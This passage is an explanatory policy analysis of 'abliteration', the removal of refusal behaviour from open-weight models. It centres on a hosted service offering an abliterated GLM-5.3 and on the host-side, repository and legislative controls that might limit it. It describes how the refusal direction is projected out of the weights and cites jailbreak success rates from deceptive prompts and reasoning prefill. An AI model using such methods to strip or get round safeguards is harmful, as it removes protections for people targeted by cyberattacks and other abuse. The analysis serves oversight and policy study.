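Computer security falls between the two. Breaking into systems takes technical knowledge, but defenders need much of it too. Casper and colleagues list the effect of filtering on such skills as an open question. Many of the reported uses of abliterated models, including pornography and scam calls, need little or no rare knowledge. For those uses, the model's tendency to refuse is still the only safeguard in the weights.

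## The hosted Abliteration.ai service and proposals to limit access

Some safeguards operate outside a model's weights. A company that runs a model for customers can screen their requests and close accounts, and a site that distributes model files can choose which ones to carry. Abliteration.ai, a startup in Palo Alto, California, could screen requests to the edited models it hosts and close accounts, but it promotes the models as rarely refusing requests.

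### What hosting changes

The company's main model, launched at the end of August 2026, is an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Customers use it through a web browser or an API, which lets their own programs send it requests. According to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, the company removed the refusals by orthogonalisation, another name for projecting the refusal direction out of the weights. The company claims on its website that the model's reasoning and coding abilities "carry over unchanged".

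Anthropic's tests of its own abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 roughly support that claim. *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) reports that the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of refusal, while the edited copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Anthropic found no significant loss of capability. But it did not test Abliteration.ai's version, and it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3.

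Few people could run this model themselves. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives its size as 320 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the weights alone take up 640 gigabytes. Even rounded to half a byte each, they take up 160 gigabytes, several times the memory of a consumer graphics card. Heretic had already made it possible to edit smaller models without expertise, and with a hosted service users don't need their own hardware either.

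*Guardrails Under Test* anticipated such a service in July 2026. It described the size of the largest models as "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", which would disappear once someone with enough hardware served an edited copy. Its hypothetical host was in a permissive jurisdiction, but Abliteration.ai is based in the United States.

The service matters more because GLM-5.3 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives Anthropic's results for a test in which models attack the Chrome browser in an isolated environment. GLM-5.3 produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities, did so in 56, but the difference could be due to chance. A US government assessment also found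 that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos in its ability to automate such attacks.

On 23 October, Abliteration.ai added a cheaper model, which it says is a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) quotes the company offering it to "defenders who need access to the most cyber-capable models". That description is doubtful because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% in Anthropic's comparison, although Abliteration.ai appears to have used a later release. The lower price gives more people access to the service, but not necessarily to the abilities that make the GLM version worrying.

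### Whether defenders need it

Abliteration.ai argues that defenders have to reproduce attacks to stop them. Its co-founder, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, wants defenders to be able to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors would do. The cheaper model appeared in the same week that researchers disclosed two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites. Developers were rushing to repair their sites before attackers reached them. A model that refused to discuss the flaws would have been little help to them, but Abliteration.ai's model would also have helped the attackers.

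The evidence for the company's argument varies by task. Carleo and colleagues found that abliteration helped the larger models they tested write deliberately flawed programs. But on the defensive tasks that Isaac and Gervais tested, fine-tuning helped much more than removing refusals did. Security firms are also divided over whether they need edited models.

Defenders could instead use a closed model that has fewer restrictions for approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. According to an August 2026 news report by Baptista and Chen, Z.ai objects to this arrangement because it thinks advanced defensive tools should be open to smaller security teams and open-source developers, not controlled by a few companies. That is a fair objection to how companies might choose whom to approve, but it does not justify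 a host selling access without knowing who its customers are.

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and predicts that people will use them to cause harm. The comparison is loose, but it fits earlier findings that a model can recognise harm without refusing. In one example Anthropic published, the abliterated GLM-5.3 worked through ethical objections to a violent request and then complied. Yoon's prediction is harder to assess because there is no public record of how customers use Abliteration.ai.

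### The company's own limits

An Abliteration.ai spokesperson told Gizmodo that its models will not write text describing child sexual abuse material or self-harm and cannot generate images or video. The company is also working on ways to prevent violence. If these limits work, a host can block particular kinds of content even when it sells a model for its lack of refusals, so what the models still allow is partly a business decision.

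Customers can add a moderation layer with their own rules. This lets a business that builds a product on the model control what its users see. It does not stop a customer who wants harmful answers, because that customer can leave the layer off.

SC Media reported in September that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. In October it advertised "zero input/output retention", which suggests that it does not keep customers' requests or the model's replies. Businesses with confidential code have good reason to want that. But without those records, it would be difficult to investigate an attack or to notice a harmful project that a customer had split into many ordinary-looking requests.

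### Controls at hosting companies

A hosting company can run a classifier, a separate model that checks each request or reply and blocks the dangerous ones. Abliteration does not affect the classifier because it changes only the chat model's weights. Customers also cannot switch the classifier off if the host controls it.

Attackers are hard to identify because security testers ask for similar things. Suppose that 10 of a host's 10,000 customers are planning attacks, and a classifier flags 90% of them along with 5% of everyone else. It would flag 9 attackers and about 500 legitimate customers, so fewer than one in fifty flagged accounts would belong to an attacker. Blocking all the flagged accounts would bring back the over-refusal that customers came to avoid.

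Identity checks help with this by giving the host information that the request does not contain. A host could let a verified security firm do work that it blocks for an anonymous account, and it would know whom to report if the firm misused its access. Criminals can still use stolen identities or work for a legitimate customer, so the checks would mostly deter people unwilling to go to that trouble.

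*Guardrails Under Test* proposes that companies that host models should check customers who use edited models at scale, in proportion to the risk. It would also extend duties to the providers of the underlying computers. Those duties would matter if Abliteration.ai tightened its rules, because a rejected customer could rent servers and run an edited model on them. But one country's rules would not bind a host elsewhere, and a customer can reach a foreign website as easily as a domestic one.

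### Removal from repositories and testing before release

Sites such as Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for "harmful purposes", according to WXXI News's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led. An abliterated model fits that category poorly because abliteration involves no training. A site could instead restrict models whose refusals have been removed, but it would then have to decide how to treat copies that researchers use.

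Removing abliterated models from the sites that host them would have little effect on a company like Abliteration.ai, which makes its own versions from the original weights. Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, is already working to keep the program available in case sites start removing these models.

Testing a model before release can affect every later copy. *Guardrails Under Test* proposes that developers of the most capable open models try to remove their own safeguards and publish the results. If the safeguards come off easily and the model is highly capable, the developer might restrict or cancel the release. According to the article, as of July 2026 no developer was known to have published such a test for a major open-weight release.

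Z.ai took limited precautions with GLM-5.3. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, and it published scores for the model's hacking ability. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring help only if whoever hosts the model runs them. The trained refusals are part of the downloaded weights, but Anthropic's test showed that abliteration removes most of them.

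In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, ReFAT protected Llama-3 against standard ablation but not against Heretic, so a developer who tested only standard ablation could publish a misleadingly reassuring result. Even a model that resists abliteration may be vulnerable to attacks that leave its weights unchanged. Anthropic used such attacks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, succeeding 64% of the time with a deceptive prompt and 92% of the time by prefilling the model's reasoning.

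### Why these controls do not reach a private copy

A hosting company can refuse a customer who needs its servers, but someone who runs a downloaded model at home needs nothing further from the developer, the repository or a host. That person can also switch off any filter that came with the file, or not install it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, noted in its assessment of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists jailbreak prompts.

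Removing a file from Hugging Face does not delete the copies people have already made. A release test can stop a developer from publishing the next model, but it has no effect on GLM-5.3, which is already public. A law against modifying models would be hard to enforce against someone who edits one offline and never shares it. The police might find the modified copy while investigating another crime, but by then the person may already have used it to help commit that crime.

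For now, hardware limits which models people can run at home, so controls on hosts matter most for the largest models. That protection weakens as smaller models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

### What governments have done

In late April 2026, NCITE demonstrated abliterated models to members of the US House of Representatives. Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee, said he was frightened by how readily available the software was "on kind of the black market". Thousands of these models are openly available on Hugging Face, though, so it is possible to ask the site to act. The demonstration drew attention to abliteration but did not measure how much the models help an attacker.

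Federal policy has mostly focused on companies that train the largest models. In August, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary safety check for new models before release, but exempted open-source models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove. Gizmodo reported in early September that no other federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, called it alarming that American companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation". Ordinary criminal law still applies to customers who use Abliteration.ai to break into a computer.

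The administration also considered banning the domestic use of Chinese open models, according to press reports from July. Such a ban could stop Abliteration.ai from offering GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek in the United States, but the company could edit an American open model instead. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, opposed the ban in an open letter that Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed. He argued that open weights let more researchers find and fix dangerous flaws. That is generally true, but a new release does not fix the copies people already have, and nobody has to install it.

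Several bills would go further than the voluntary check:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A startup founded in 2025 is very unlikely to meet the second condition, and no company can shut down a copy on someone else's computer.
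- The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight of advanced AI, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports. Blocking could work on an American open model before its release, but not on weights that a foreign developer has already published.

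None of these had become law by the end of November, and their reported terms are not aimed at people who edit models or at hosts that serve the edited models.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and someone who modifies a model can become a provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set an indicative threshold of more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

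Abliteration falls far below that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, and running a model takes about two. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

Running 100,000 tokens of prompts through it to estimate a refusal direction needs

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁵ = 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations,

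or about two billionths as much. Even a search that repeated this a million times would use less than 1% of the original computing. By the Commission's measure, then, someone who abliterates a model would not normally take on a provider's duties, even though the edit removes most of its refusals. The threshold is only indicative, and other parts of the Act may apply to a company that builds a service on the edited model. The example also falls short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, by a factor of about 16, before anyone edits it.

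The November 2026 elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the US Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote that it was still unclear on 1 December what form any AI legislation would take, and that the states might act first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks, but only for developers of the most advanced models. Such a requirement would not cover most people who edit models.
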